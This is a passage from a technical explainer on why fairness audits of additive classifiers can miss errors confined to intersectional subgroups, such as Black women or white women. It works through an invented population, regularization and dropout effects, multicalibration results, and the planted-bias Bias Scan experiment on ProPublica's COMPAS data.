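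*Covariate adjustment and prediction of mean response in randomised trials* (2017) shows that a logistic regression with a term for treatment gives a consistent estimate of each treatment group's average outcome even if the rest of the model is wrong. Medical statisticians find this property reassuring because a trial needs only those averages, but the guarantee doesn't cover the rate for a combination of attributes. For the same reason, an audit of one attribute at a time can pass a classifier that misfits a subgroup.

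The exact pattern depends on how the analyst fits and checks the model. *The Balance Property* (2026) proves that predicted and observed totals match under the canonical link, which is the log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes, but generally not under other links. A probit model, which uses the normal curve instead of log-odds, therefore reproduces the pattern only approximately. The model must also include both indicators, because without a term for race, the residuals of Black people need not sum to zero.

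Many machine-learning programs add a penalty that shrinks coefficients towards zero. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared coefficients multiplied by a chosen weight, the residuals of women sum to that weight times the coefficient for sex. In the invented population, a weight of 1 makes the predicted number of women with the outcome differ from the actual 110 by about half a person, but a much heavier penalty would make the difference noticeable. The equations also apply only to the training data. In a fresh sample of the same size, the sum of women's residuals would typically differ from zero by eight or nine people by chance alone.

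### The invented population, fitted

To find K for the invented population, start from the observed numbers of positive outcomes, which are 50 for Black women, 40 for Black men, 60 for white women and 80 for white men. The fitted numbers must be 50 − K, 40 + K, 60 + K and 80 − K. They must also contain no interaction in log-odds, a condition that the statistician M. S. Bartlett formulated in 1935 and that Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, illustrated with medical treatments. Being Black must then multiply the odds by the same factor for women as for men, so

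(50 − K)/(50 + K) × (80 − K)/(320 + K) = (40 + K)/(160 − K) × (60 + K)/(240 − K)

The solution is K ≈ 13.2. The fitted rates are close to those from least squares but not identical, because the two methods measure closeness differently:

| Subgroup | People | Actual rate | Least squares | Logistic regression | Sum of logistic residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 50% | 35.6% | 36.8% | +13.2 people |
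| Black men | 200 | 20% | 27.2% | 26.6% | −13.2 people |
| White women | 300 | 20% | 24.8% | 24.4% | −13.2 people |
| White men | 400 | 20% | 16.4% | 16.7% | +13.2 people |

The logistic model predicts the exact number of positive outcomes among the 400 women (110), the 600 men (120), Black people (90) and white people (140). But it predicts about 13 too few for Black women and for white men, and about 13 too many for Black men and for white women. Because the error is the same number of people in every cell, the error in the rate is largest in the smallest cell. With a million people in the same proportions, the fitted rates would be identical and K would be about 13,200.

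In the population, neither being a woman nor being Black changes the odds without the other, but the two together multiply them by 4. The additive model instead assigns an odds ratio of 1.61 to being a woman and 1.81 to being Black, and it reproduces about 61% of Black women's excess in log-odds.

A coefficient can disagree with a simple comparison of averages even when no absorption has occurred. Simpson constructed an example in which a treatment multiplies the odds of survival by 1.2 for both men and women, yet treated and untreated people have identical survival rates when the sexes are combined. Because the odds ratio is the same for both sexes, there is no interaction. An additive logistic regression therefore fits all four combinations of sex and treatment perfectly, and its treatment coefficient is positive.

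### The crossed case

In some populations the additive model's main effects are zero even though the disparity is large. Suppose the four subgroups are the same size, with rates of 30% for Black women and white men and 10% for Black men and white women. The average rate is then 20% for women, men, Black people and white people. The best additive model, whether fitted by least squares or logistic regression, predicts 20% for everybody, which is ten points too low for Black women and white men and ten points too high for Black men and white women.

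No effect has been absorbed here, because with equal cells these rates are a pure interaction as Lengerich and colleagues define it.

With the invented population's cell sizes, the crossed rates are no longer a pure interaction. The contrast is 40 points, so k is 1.92 and the residual for Black women is +19.2. Least squares predicts 10.8% for Black women, 19.6% for Black men, 16.4% for white women and 25.2% for white men. Black women get the lowest prediction, although they and white men share the highest actual rate. White men are four times as numerous as Black women, so they pull the main effects towards higher rates for men and for white people.

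### Attributes with more than two values

Most records of race or ethnicity have more than two categories. The residuals still sum to zero within each category and within each sex, but a single K no longer describes them. Each racial group has its own residual total for women and an equal and opposite total for men, and the women's totals sum to zero across the groups.

The coefficient for one category can also contain the effects of another. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2022) shows this problem, called contamination bias, in a stylised version of Project STAR, a trial that randomly assigned pupils within each school to a small class, a class with a full-time teaching aide, or an ordinary class. One imaginary school puts 5% of its pupils in small classes, 45% in classes with an aide and 50% in ordinary classes. A second school of the same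 size puts 45%, 45% and 10% in these classes, respectively. Small classes have no effect in either school, and the aide raises scores by one unit, but only in the second school. A regression with a term for each kind of class and a term for the school estimates that small classes lower scores by 0.47.

Suppose men are 5% Asian, 45% Black and 50% white, and women are 45% Asian, 45% Black and 10% white. Black women have an outcome rate of 50%, and everyone else has a rate of 20%. An additive least-squares model gives Asian people a coefficient of −14 points relative to white people, even though Asian and white people of the same sex have the same rate.

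Because Black women have a higher rate of the outcome, the model's term for sex adds 19 percentage points to the prediction for every woman. In this population, 90% of Asian people are women but only 17% of white people are, so that term alone would make the average prediction much higher for Asian people. The two groups' actual averages are equal, and the model has to match them, so it gives Asian people a negative coefficient. It then predicts a rate of about 22% for Asian women, which is close to their true rate, but about 3% for Asian men, whose true rate is 20%.

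These proportions are extreme. The coefficient for Asian people is the negative of the model's sex effect multiplied by the share of women among Asian people minus the share among white people. It is zero when the two shares are equal, as they roughly are in many general populations. But religion and ethnicity are often strongly related, and two attributes can also be strongly related in a selected group, such as defendants or job applicants. Even when the coefficient for Asian people is zero, the predictions are wrong because the sex term still raises them for Asian and white women.

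Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also checked the size of the bias in the real trial. The effects of small classes and aides differed enough between schools to allow a sizeable bias, but the bias was probably minimal because those differences were largely unrelated to the shares of pupils assigned to each kind of class. Contamination is therefore a possibility to check in each dataset, because the algebra alone gives little indication of its size.

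### From treatment effects to predictions

With only two categories, there is no contamination. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues credit Joshua Angrist with showing in 1998 that when a single yes-or-no treatment is randomly assigned within groups, its coefficient is a weighted average of its effects in those groups, with no negative weights. Each group's weight is proportional to its size times the share treated times the share untreated.

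The same formula reproduces the race coefficient in the invented population. A quarter of the 400 women are Black, which gives a weight of 400 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 75. A third of the 600 men are Black, which gives a weight of 133. Women therefore have 36% of the total weight. The gap between Black and white people is 30 points among women and zero among men, so the coefficient is 36% of 30, or 10.8, as found above.

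The economist Tymon Słoczyński (2022), cited by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, writes this coefficient as a weighted average of two figures. Both average the race gaps for women and men, one using the shares of women and men among Black people and the other using the shares among white people. A third of Black people are women, so the Black average is 10 points. Three-sevenths of white people are women, so the white average is 12.9. The coefficient of 10.8 puts 72% of the weight on the Black average, although Black people make up only 30% of the population. Słoczyński shows that the smaller group tends to get the larger weight. If sex and race are independent, the two averages are equal and the weights make no difference.

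Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that contamination also arises without an experiment, in purely descriptive comparisons such as studies of disparities between several racial groups. The results therefore apply to the coefficients of an additive classifier fitted by least squares on sex and race alone. In a logistic regression, the results are approximate because a person's influence on the fit also depends on the predicted probability. If the model includes other variables, some of the weights can become negative unless those variables enter flexibly enough.

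The causal interpretation does not carry over to the invented population, because race was not assigned at random there, so 10.8 points is not the effect of being Black. A weighted average can also be a poor basis for prediction, even when it is a good answer about a treatment. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a drug may need only its average effect, but a classifier with a race coefficient of 10.8 points applies that figure to every individual, although the actual gap is 30 points among women and zero among men.

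To remove contamination, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest estimating each treatment's effect in a sample that contains only people who received that treatment and untreated people. This gives a legitimate average effect, but a classifier built on that average would still misfit Black women. They also suggest adding product terms between the treatments and the control variables, which allows the effect to differ between groups and would also correct the predictions for each combination of sex and race. They caution that the estimates from this second method can be very imprecise when some groups contain few people who received a particular treatment, which in an audit means a racial group with few women or few men.

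## Which classifiers lack the interaction

The formulas above apply to additive models. Other classifiers can make similar errors because the model's form excludes the interaction, a penalty suppresses it during training, the data omit the protected attributes, or the subgroup has too few members to learn from.

### Forms with no room for an interaction

Logistic regression without product terms is the simplest example of a classifier that lacks the interaction. A points-based risk score is also additive, because it assigns points for each characteristic and adds them up. Converting the total into a risk band does not change that.

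Generalized additive models replace each coefficient with a curve. For example, predicted risk can rise with age until 40 and then fall, but the age curve is the same for women and men. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree of depth one splits people only once, such as by whether they are women, so a sum of such trees is additive however many there are. A tree of depth two can split by sex and then race, so it can give Black women a value of their own. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, use this property to measure the interactions in a neural network by fitting trees of depth one to the network's output, then trees of depth two to what remains, and so on.

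Additive models often predict well. With 25 variables there are 300 possible pairs and 2,300 possible triples, and a search through them will find many interactions due to chance. A logistic regression needs no product term if the data have a single column with four categories for the combinations of sex and race, because each combination then gets its own coefficient.

A model can also miss an interaction that it is able to represent. When the four subgroups are equally large and their rates follow the crossed pattern, splitting by sex alone or by race alone does not improve the fit. A tree that chooses one split at a time may therefore stop before it has split on both. The Florida experiment compares a logistic regression with a random forest, whose deeper trees can represent the interaction.

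### Penalties and dropout

The penalty on squared coefficients mentioned above is called ridge, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values instead. Both help stop a model from fitting noise. The penalty on a coefficient of a given size is the same however many people it affects, but a term for a small subgroup improves the overall fit less than an equally large term for half the population. Both penalties therefore shrink the subgroup's term more.

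Suppose one group in the invented population has a rate 30 points above everyone else's, and a least-squares model includes both main effects and the product term. Adding a ridge penalty with a weight of 50, or a lasso penalty with a weight of 54, to the sum of squared errors leaves these coefficients:

| Group with the higher rate | People | Without penalty | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
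| All women | 400 | 30 | 24.1 | 18.8 |
| All Black people | 300 | 30 | 23.0 | 17.1 |
| Black women only | 100 | 30 | 15.9 | 0 |

In the last row, ridge also raises the main effects for sex and race from zero to 3.2 and 4.0 points, because several small coefficients have a lower sum of squares than one large one. The model predicts 42.1% for Black women instead of 50%, so the main effects absorb some of the interaction even though the model has the product term. The lasso predicts 23% for everyone. Rescaling the columns to have equal spread, a common precaution, narrows the difference between the rows, but the lasso still removes the product term before it removes an equally large main effect.

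A penalty of fixed weight has less effect as the amount of data grows. With 10,000 people in the same proportions, the ridge model predicts 48.6% for Black women. But if the program adds the penalty to the average error instead of the total error, extra data doesn't change the shrinkage.

Dropout, a common technique for training neural networks, sets randomly chosen values to zero at each training step. If it zeroes each input with probability p, a main effect is kept with probability 1 − p, but the product female × Black is kept only if both inputs are, which has probability (1 − p)². At p = 20%, these probabilities are 80% and 64%. Lengerich and colleagues prove that dropout shrinks the average output of a function by these factors, and shrinks the training signal for an interaction in the same way. They argue that more data cannot remove this bias. However, their theorem concerns averages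 over inputs with some values missing. Only Black women have a 1 for both inputs, so a flexible enough network could still learn their rate from the training steps in which neither input is zeroed.

Dropout is useful because many of the interactions it suppresses are spurious. In one experiment, Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on 1,500 records with 25 inputs and an outcome that was pure noise. Dropout reduced the spurious effects the networks learned, especially those involving several variables. Weight decay, the ridge penalty applied to a network, had only a modest effect on interactions. In a document-classification task with a planted effect, the best dropout rate was 0.375 when the effect depended on one variable, 0.25 when it depended on two and 0.125 when it depended on three. Choosing the rate by performance can therefore preserve an interaction that matters to average accuracy,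 but it may not preserve one confined to a small subgroup, because that interaction barely affects the average.

### Withheld attributes

When developers leave sex and race out of a classifier's inputs, other recorded characteristics can act as proxies, but usually imperfect ones. Suppose the only input is a column that marks 60% of Black women and 10% of everyone else in the invented population. The outcome rate is 32% among the people it marks and 21.4% among the rest, so those rates are the best predictions available. The average prediction for Black women is 27.8%, although their true rate is 50%. Anyone else with the mark gets a prediction of 32%, when the true rate for that group is 20%.

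The guarantee of exact group averages also no longer holds, because it requires a term for each attribute. With the proxy alone, a logistic regression matches the totals for marked and unmarked people, but it predicts about 95 positive outcomes among women, who had 110, and about 73 among Black people, who had 90. The residuals no longer alternate between +K and −K. In this example, an audit by sex or race alone would find a discrepancy that it would miss if the classifier used both attributes.

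*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines when people with equal scores have equal outcome rates in every group. It considers six ways in which groups can differ. The best possible score that doesn't use group membership is guaranteed to meet this criterion in only one of them, where people with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk whatever their group. If Black women have a higher outcome rate than other people with the same characteristics, that condition fails, and neither more records nor a more flexible model will restore it. The best possible score that uses group membership as well as the other characteristics meets the criterion in all six cases.

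If the inputs reveal a person's group exactly, withholding the group label does not change the best possible score. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) relies on this principle to seek calibration without group labels. It notes that the inputs the model uses must still contain the group information, which may be lost when a system compresses two face images into a few summary values.

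### Too few examples

A model with a suitable form and all the relevant inputs may still miss the interaction if its training data include too few records of the subgroup. A decision tree that requires at least 160 records in each final group cannot separate the 100 Black women in the invented population. It can separate them in a population of 2,000 with the same proportions. More data can fix this estimation problem, but not a missing product term.

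With very few records, the additive model may still be the better choice. Under least squares, it misses Black women's rate by 14.4 points. A model with a product term estimates that rate directly, but with random error. Ignoring the additive model's smaller random error, the model with the product term is more accurate for Black women once the data include about 12 of them. If their rate were 25% instead of 50%, the additive model would miss it by only 2.4 points, and the data would have to include about 325 Black women before the product term improved accuracy.

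These calculations assume that the new records come from the same population and that the model can use them. In practice, giving a subgroup a larger share of the training data has less predictable results. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) describes experiments in which models were fine-tuned on datasets with different subgroup shares. It concludes that existing explanations, including the idea that under-represented subgroups benefit from a larger share, do not reliably account for the results.

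### Average loss and subgroup error

Training minimises average loss, for example the mean squared error, over everyone in the data. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, show how far this controls errors within a group. A model's excess risk is its average loss minus that of the best possible score, which knows both the recorded characteristics and the person's group. The calibration gap for a group is the average difference between members' scores and the outcome rate among members with the same score. For squared error, the theorem states that

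calibration gap ≤ 2 × √(excess risk / group's share of the population)

With squared error, excess risk equals the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the best ones. A group contributes its own average squared distance multiplied by its share, and that contribution cannot exceed the total. Dividing the excess risk by the group's share and taking the square root therefore gives an upper bound on the error within the group. The factor of 2 makes the bound also cover a related criterion, that people with equal scores have equal outcome rates in every group.

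The bound is weak for small groups. In the invented population, the additive least-squares model has an excess risk of only 0.0043, yet the theorem allows a gap of up to 42 points for Black women. The actual gap is 14.4 points. In a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, an error of 14.4 points for every member would add only 0.0002 to the mean squared error. To guarantee a gap below five points for that subgroup, the excess risk would have to be below about 0.000006. Developers normally cannot check whether the excess risk is that low, because they do not know the loss of the best possible score.

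Liu and colleagues also split excess risk into three parts. The first is the gap between the fitted model and the best model of the same form, which includes the error from having too few records. The second is the gap between that best model and the best score based on the available inputs, which includes the error from a missing product term. The third comes from information about group membership that the inputs lack. More records reliably reduce only the first part.

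Even a model with the right form and inputs needs enough data from each group. Liu and colleagues construct cases in which the calibration gap is likely to be at least of the order of 1/√(pn), where n is the number of training records and p is the smallest group's share. The expected number of records from that group is pn, so halving the gap takes about four times as many records from it.

In another test, logistic regression predicted who earned more than $50,000, using census records of 48,842 people. It was close to calibrated for combinations of race and gender, meaning that the groups' confidence intervals overlapped in most or all tenths of the score range. Overlap is weak evidence for small groups because their intervals are wide. Still, the result suggests that an additive model can do reasonably well when interactions are small. More training data reduced differences between groups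 with the same score, and a stronger lasso penalty increased them.

### Large networks without correction

A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, prove that ordinary training can in principle achieve this. They consider a network of size n that minimises squared error, and groups that a smaller network of size k can identify. If the large network is miscalibrated for such a group, attaching the small network to correct it would reduce the loss. The loss cannot keep falling substantially as n grows, so for most values of n the best network has little miscalibration left in these groups.

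There are at most (k + 2)/α exceptions, where the square root of α is roughly the permitted error. With k = 1 and an error of 0.01, there could be 30,000 exceptional sizes, which is few compared with the range of sizes in use. But this error is the group's average miscalibration multiplied by its share of the population. An error of 0.01 therefore permits predictions that are off by an average of ten percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the population, and sets no useful limit for a group that makes up 1%.

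Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that "fairness comes for free". Their theorem does not cover actual training algorithms or the amount of data required. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, add that a developer cannot use it to determine which groups a network of a given size will be calibrated for. In logistic regression, minimising loss does not always achieve even overall calibration, as the fitted rates for the invented population showed.

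*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary training with algorithms that correct predictions group by group. The nine datasets had 10 to 20 groups each, including Black women in census data. On most of the tables of personal records, correction helped neural networks, random forests and logistic regression little or not at all. Mortgage applications were an exception, where correction reduced the largest group error by 0.03 to 0.07. On images and text, correction helped in five of six cases. In one of them, it reduced the largest group error of DistilBERT, a language model, from 0.060 to 0.043. Isotonic regression, which recalibrates all scores together without using groups, reduced it to 0.032, so much of the original error was probably not specific to any group.

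A model may still be inaccurate for some groups even when correction does not improve it. On a medical dataset of about 11,000 people, the largest group error was 0.086 for an ordinary neural network and 0.076 after the better correction, a difference within the variation between runs. Correction also uses records that could have trained the model, which is a disadvantage when a subgroup is small.

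Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, found that ordinary training often left subgroup errors that their correction reduced. But their starting models for tabular data were linear, so the results provide little evidence about flexible ones. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) applied a correction to boosted trees in use at Meta, and it outperformed the existing overall recalibration on 24 of 27 models. This suggests that the trees' flexibility had not removed all the errors that depended on combinations of inputs. But the comparison used general performance measures, so it does not show how many of those errors involved race or sex.

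## The planted-bias experiment on the COMPAS data

Ravishankar and colleagues tested absorption on real records with a working audit. They distorted the training data for a subgroup they chose, so they knew whom the resulting error should affect and how large it should be. They could compare both with the audit's output.

### From distorted data to an audit score

The researchers split a dataset into training and test records, then distort the training records of one subgroup so that the odds of the outcome there are Δ times their true value. They train a classifier on the altered training set and use it to predict outcomes for the unaltered test records. Finally, they run Bias Scan, which Zhang and Neill introduced in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016). It compares predictions with outcomes and returns the subgroup where the two differ most significantly.

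If p is someone's true probability of the outcome, differential sampling bias changes it to Δp/(Δp + 1 − p) in the training data. This adds log Δ to the log-odds of every member of the subgroup. Collecting more records from a subgroup is not differential sampling bias if people with the same characteristics keep the same probability of the outcome. The bias can also arise when nobody selected records unfairly. Ravishankar and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained in one jurisdiction and used in another, where some groups reoffend at different rates.

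Bias Scan's score for a subgroup measures how much multiplying the predicted odds of all its members by a single factor improves the fit to the outcomes. The experiment tested only for predictions that were too high, so the factor had to be below 1. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and it is zero if no such factor improves the fit.

The first theorem gives the score that planted bias should produce. Let pᵢ be the true probability for person i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that person had the outcome and 0 otherwise. As the training data grow, the score of the distorted subgroup S approaches

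F(S) = F₀(S) + Σ [log(Δpᵢ + 1 − pᵢ) − yᵢ log Δ]

where the sum runs over the subgroup's members in the test data. F₀ is the corresponding score without planted bias, which comes from chance differences between outcomes and true probabilities. The formula applies once Δ is large enough to make the predictions for S too high overall. Below that point the score is zero.

Suppose everyone in the invented population has a true rate of 20%, and a Δ of 4 produced the 50% recorded for Black women. The test data contain 100 Black women, of whom 20 have the outcome. A classifier that has learned the 50% rate gets a score of 100 × log 1.6 − 20 × log 4, or 19.3. The additive logistic model predicts 36.8% and gets 6.7. It reproduces 61% of the distortion in log-odds but gets only 35% of the first classifier's score, because the score grows roughly with the square of the error.

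### When a score counts as a detection

Bias Scan picks the highest score among many subgroups, so chance alone will usually give a score above zero even if the classifier is perfect. The second theorem provides a threshold that the highest score will exceed with probability at most α when there is no bias:

h(α) = 0.202M + 0.523 z√M

M is the number of distinct combinations of characteristics in the test data, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (1.64 for 5%). With 100 combinations, the threshold is 28.8. This threshold is conservative because the proof covers every possible set of combinations, many more than the scan can return.

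The score of a distorted subgroup grows in proportion to the number of people in the test data, while the threshold stays the same. The third theorem is that any Δ above 1 will push the score over the threshold if the test set is large enough. The fourth gives the smallest Δ that guarantees detection with a fixed test set and unlimited training data. In the example above, with 100 combinations of characteristics, this Δ is about 5.3. It would be about 3.4 if the test data contained 200 Black women instead of 100.

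All four theorems assume that the classifier is consistent, meaning that with enough data its predictions approach the true probabilities in the population its training data came from. If that population is distorted, a consistent classifier learns the distortion exactly. The theorems also require training data that cover the combinations of characteristics found in the test data, and probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. An additive logistic regression is not consistent when the data contain an interaction in log-odds, and planting bias in one combination of sex and race will generally create such an interaction.

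The false-alarm guarantee also requires consistency. An additive classifier trained on unbiased data can score above the threshold because it lacks a product term, so a high score alone does not show that the training data were biased.

### The defendants and the planted bias

The news organisation ProPublica published the data in 2016 with an investigation arguing that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The records cover 7,214 people in Broward County whom officials assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014, and show whether police arrested each person again within two years. Ravishankar and colleagues trained their own classifiers to predict rearrest instead of studying the commercial score. The classifiers used five categorical variables: gender, race, the degree of the charge, whether the defendant was under 25, and the number of earlier offences (zero, one to five, or more than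 five).

Each trial used a random 80% of the records for training and the other 20% for testing. The bias came from redrawing the chosen subgroup's training records with replacement, giving people who had been rearrested Δ times the weight of those who had not. The classifier would then overestimate that subgroup's risk. Δ ranged from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.25.

The planted bias affected either all women or white women only. The researchers trained logistic regressions without product terms and random forests, and averaged the results over 100 trials for every combination of subgroup, classifier and Δ. They recorded the distorted subgroup's score and the highest score that Bias Scan found for any subgroup. They also measured the overlap between the distorted subgroup and the one the scan returned, defined as the number of test records in both divided by the number in either. An overlap of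 1 means that the scan returned exactly the distorted subgroup.

### What the audit found

| Classifier | Distorted subgroup | Subgroup's score compared with theory | Overlap at large Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | All women | Almost identical | About 1 |
| Random forest | All women | Slightly higher | About 1 |
| Random forest | White women | Higher, by a larger margin | About 0.9 |
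| Logistic regression | White women | Much lower | About 0.4 |

The additive logistic regression failed only when the bias was confined to white women. Ravishankar and colleagues attribute this to misspecification, which led the model to learn separate and much smaller biases against all women and all white people. When they added a product term for white women, the scores again matched the theory almost perfectly.

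The random forest helps to rule out a shortage of data as the explanation. It was trained on the same records, and the scan still found nearly the right people when run on its predictions. Its errors went the other way, with scores above the theoretical value. The researchers suggest that heavy resampling left some combinations of characteristics with few or no people who had avoided rearrest, so the forest's estimates for them became too extreme. They attribute the overlap of 0.9 to the small number of white women in the test data. A test set of 1,443 people would contain only about 110 of them.

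The logistic regression's success when the bias was planted in all women is weaker evidence that the model was otherwise sound. Its term for sex makes the predicted total for women match the actual total in the training data. The term can also represent the planted bias exactly, because the bias shifted all women's log-odds by the same amount.

### How much should have reached white women

The least-squares formula derived earlier gives a first estimate of the absorption if applied to log-odds. The formula uses the number of people in each cell, which Responsibly's *Demo*, part of the documentation for a fairness-auditing toolkit, provides for a filtered version of the data with 6,172 defendants. About 19% were women and 34% were white. If sex and race were independent, 47% of the planted shift would reach white women. The data include 482 white women, more than independence implies, and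 using the actual cell counts raises the figure to 53%.

By the same formula, the coefficient for being a woman should rise by 39% of the planted shift and the coefficient for being white by 21%, while the baseline falls by 7%. This agrees with the description of two smaller biases, but Ravishankar and colleagues do not report the coefficients, so only the general pattern can be compared.

Even if 53% of the shift reached white women, their score would be only a quarter to a third of the theoretical one. An interaction between race and sex already present in the real data probably reduced it further. *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (2022) gives the number of people rearrested in each group for a similar filtered version of the data. The rates were 40.2% for white men, 51.7% for other men, 35.4% for white women and 33.8% for other women. White men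 thus had a clearly lower rate than other men, while white women had a slightly higher rate than other women. This interaction is about 0.53 in log-odds, nearly four times its standard error.

Fitting a logistic regression with terms for sex and race alone to these counts, after multiplying white women's odds by Δ, gives the following predictions:

| Δ | White women's rate in training data | Prediction for white women | Prediction for other women |
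|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4% | 29.8% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 52.3% | 38.4% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 68.7% | 47.1% | 49.1% |
| 10 | 84.6% | 55.6% | 54.3% |

With no planted bias, the additive model's prediction for white women is almost six points too low, so part of the planted bias only cancels that error. At Δ = 2, the prediction is three points too high for white women and almost ten points too high for other women, whose records were not distorted.

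White women receive 56% of the planted log-odds shift at Δ = 2, 54% at Δ = 4 and 47% at Δ = 10, close to the simple formula's values. But an auditor compares the predictions with outcomes, and in that comparison the original underestimate offsets part of the shift. At Δ = 4, the predicted odds for white women are 1.6 times their true odds. Their Bias Scan score is about an eighth of the value in the first theorem, and a similar fraction at Δ = 10.

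These figures may also explain the overlap of 0.4. At Δ = 4 and Δ = 10, the subgroup with the highest score is all women. White women are 482 of the 1,175 women in Responsibly's counts, so a scan that returned all women would have an overlap of 0.41 with the distorted subgroup. A scan that returned all white people would have an overlap of 0.23. Ravishankar and colleagues do not name the subgroups that the scan returned, and an average over 100 trials could combine results for different subgroups, but the scan most likely returned all women. At Δ = 2, non-white women alone have the highest score in these counts, and the overlap would be zero.

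The calculation is a simplification. Unlike the experiment's classifiers, it merges everyone who was not white into one category and leaves out age, charge and earlier offences, which may account for some of the original interaction.

### Limits of the demonstration

The researchers knew which product term to add because they had planted the bias. A developer without that knowledge would have to consider ten pairs of predictors, most with several combinations of values, and also subgroups defined by three or more characteristics. The planted bias was also unusually easy to repair because it shifted the log-odds of all white women by the same amount, which a single product term can represent exactly. If the shift had been larger for young white women than for older ones, that term would have captured only the average shift.

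The test outcomes were free of the planted bias, but auditors seldom have such data. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, point out that evaluation data can have the same kind of flaw as training data when the recorded outcome is a proxy whose relation to the real one differs between groups. If the test records in the calculation above had the same distortion as the training records, with Δ = 4, white women's recorded rate would be 68.7%. A classifier that had learned the distortion exactly would appear accurate. The additive classifier predicts 47.1%, so an auditor would conclude that it underestimates white women's risk by more than 21 points, although it overestimates their true risk by almost 12.

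ProPublica's file already contained a sampling bias before the experiment added one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the file leaves out people assessed after 1 April 2014 unless they were rearrested. It therefore includes 998 people who should have been excluded, which raises the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This multiplies the odds of rearrest by about 1.44 overall, and by somewhat more for white defendants than for Black ones. The error does not undermine the comparison between classifiers, because the training and test records both came from this file and differed systematically only in the planted bias. But the "true" probabilities in the experiment describe the people in the file, not Broward County's defendants as a whole. Barenstein also notes that rearrest depends on how aggressively the police patrol, and misses people who offend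 without being caught.

The experiment covers one county and one intersectional subgroup. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), another analysis of the ProPublica records, cautions that results may not carry over to places with different criminal justice practices. The 100 trials are different random splits of the same 7,214 people, so they do not address this. The amount of absorption would also differ in a population with different cell sizes or a different existing interaction.

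### The stop-and-frisk data and later work

Ravishankar and colleagues ran a second study in which the bias came from an actual policy. They used 760,489 stops by New York police between 2008 and 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon. They compared all the stops with a subset in which the circumstances gave at least a 10% chance of finding a weapon, and treated the difference as a sampling bias in the race of the people stopped. Scores were consistently about 16% below the theoretical value, probably because the real bias varied between people, whereas the theory assumes a constant Δ. The result suggests that the formulas hold approximately when the bias varies somewhat. It doesn't show the effect of missing product terms, because the only classifier was a random forest. It also doesn't test whether the scan finds the right people, because the researchers didn't know the affected subgroup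 and assumed it was the one Bias Scan returned.

No direct replication of the COMPAS experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. The simulations in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* varied the size of the planted subgroup, which the COMPAS experiment held fixed. Two established audit methods, GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost, located the bias well when it affected nearly everyone in the protected class but poorly when it affected only a small part. However, those simulations compare audit methods and do not show how absorption changes with the size of the subgroup.

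In the closest later experiment, *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) planted a bias in example records given to language models, which then generated new records of the same type. The examples were balanced across the four combinations of gender and race. In census data on income, the gap between the targeted subgroup and the others widened as one model, Granite-8b, received more examples. Like the random forest, the language model could pass on a bias specific to one combination. The experiment had no additive model for comparison, so it does not test the explanation that the COMPAS results support.

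## Why audits pass a classifier that misfits a subgroup

Ravishankar and colleagues blame misspecification for the audit's failure when the bias affected only white women. For misspecification to hide a subgroup's error from an auditor completely, four things have to be true:

1. The training data contain an interaction on the scale on which the classifier adds its terms.
2. The classifier has no term for that interaction.
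3. Training makes the classifier's residuals sum to zero within each sex and each race.
4. The auditor calculates only quantities that those sums determine.

The first three concern the classifier, but the last depends on the auditor and is true of only some audits. It was not true in the Florida experiment, because Bias Scan searches combinations of attributes and the test outcomes were free of the planted bias. White women got a low score because the classifier had learned only part of the bias, not because their errors had cancelled out.

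### Average errors by sex and by race

An auditor who checks calibration one attribute at a time usually first compares each group's average prediction with its outcome rate. An additive logistic regression always passes this check on its training data, because the score equations make the residuals sum to zero within each sex and each race. The residuals of Black women can still sum to a nonzero value if those of Black men and white women offset them.

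In the invented population, the additive model therefore passes for both attributes, although its prediction for Black women is 13.2 points too low.

Standard advice on checking models may not reveal this. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* recommends at least three tests: whether the errors average to zero overall, when multiplied by each variable, and when multiplied by the model's predictions. The additive model passes the first two by construction and nearly passes the third. In the invented population, the observed outcomes multiplied by the predictions sum to 57.0, compared with 56.7 for the predicted outcomes. The guide does warn that passing a limited set of tests cannot establish calibration, and it mentions products of two variables as a further check.

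In the guide's own example, zero average error for each sex does not identify the best-calibrated model. The example compares several models of the cost of 82,017 workers' compensation claims. A Poisson regression, which satisfies the same score equations, has an average error of zero for women and for men on the training data. Boosted trees do not, even after a correction for their overall bias, but the corrected trees are the best calibrated overall, according to the guide.

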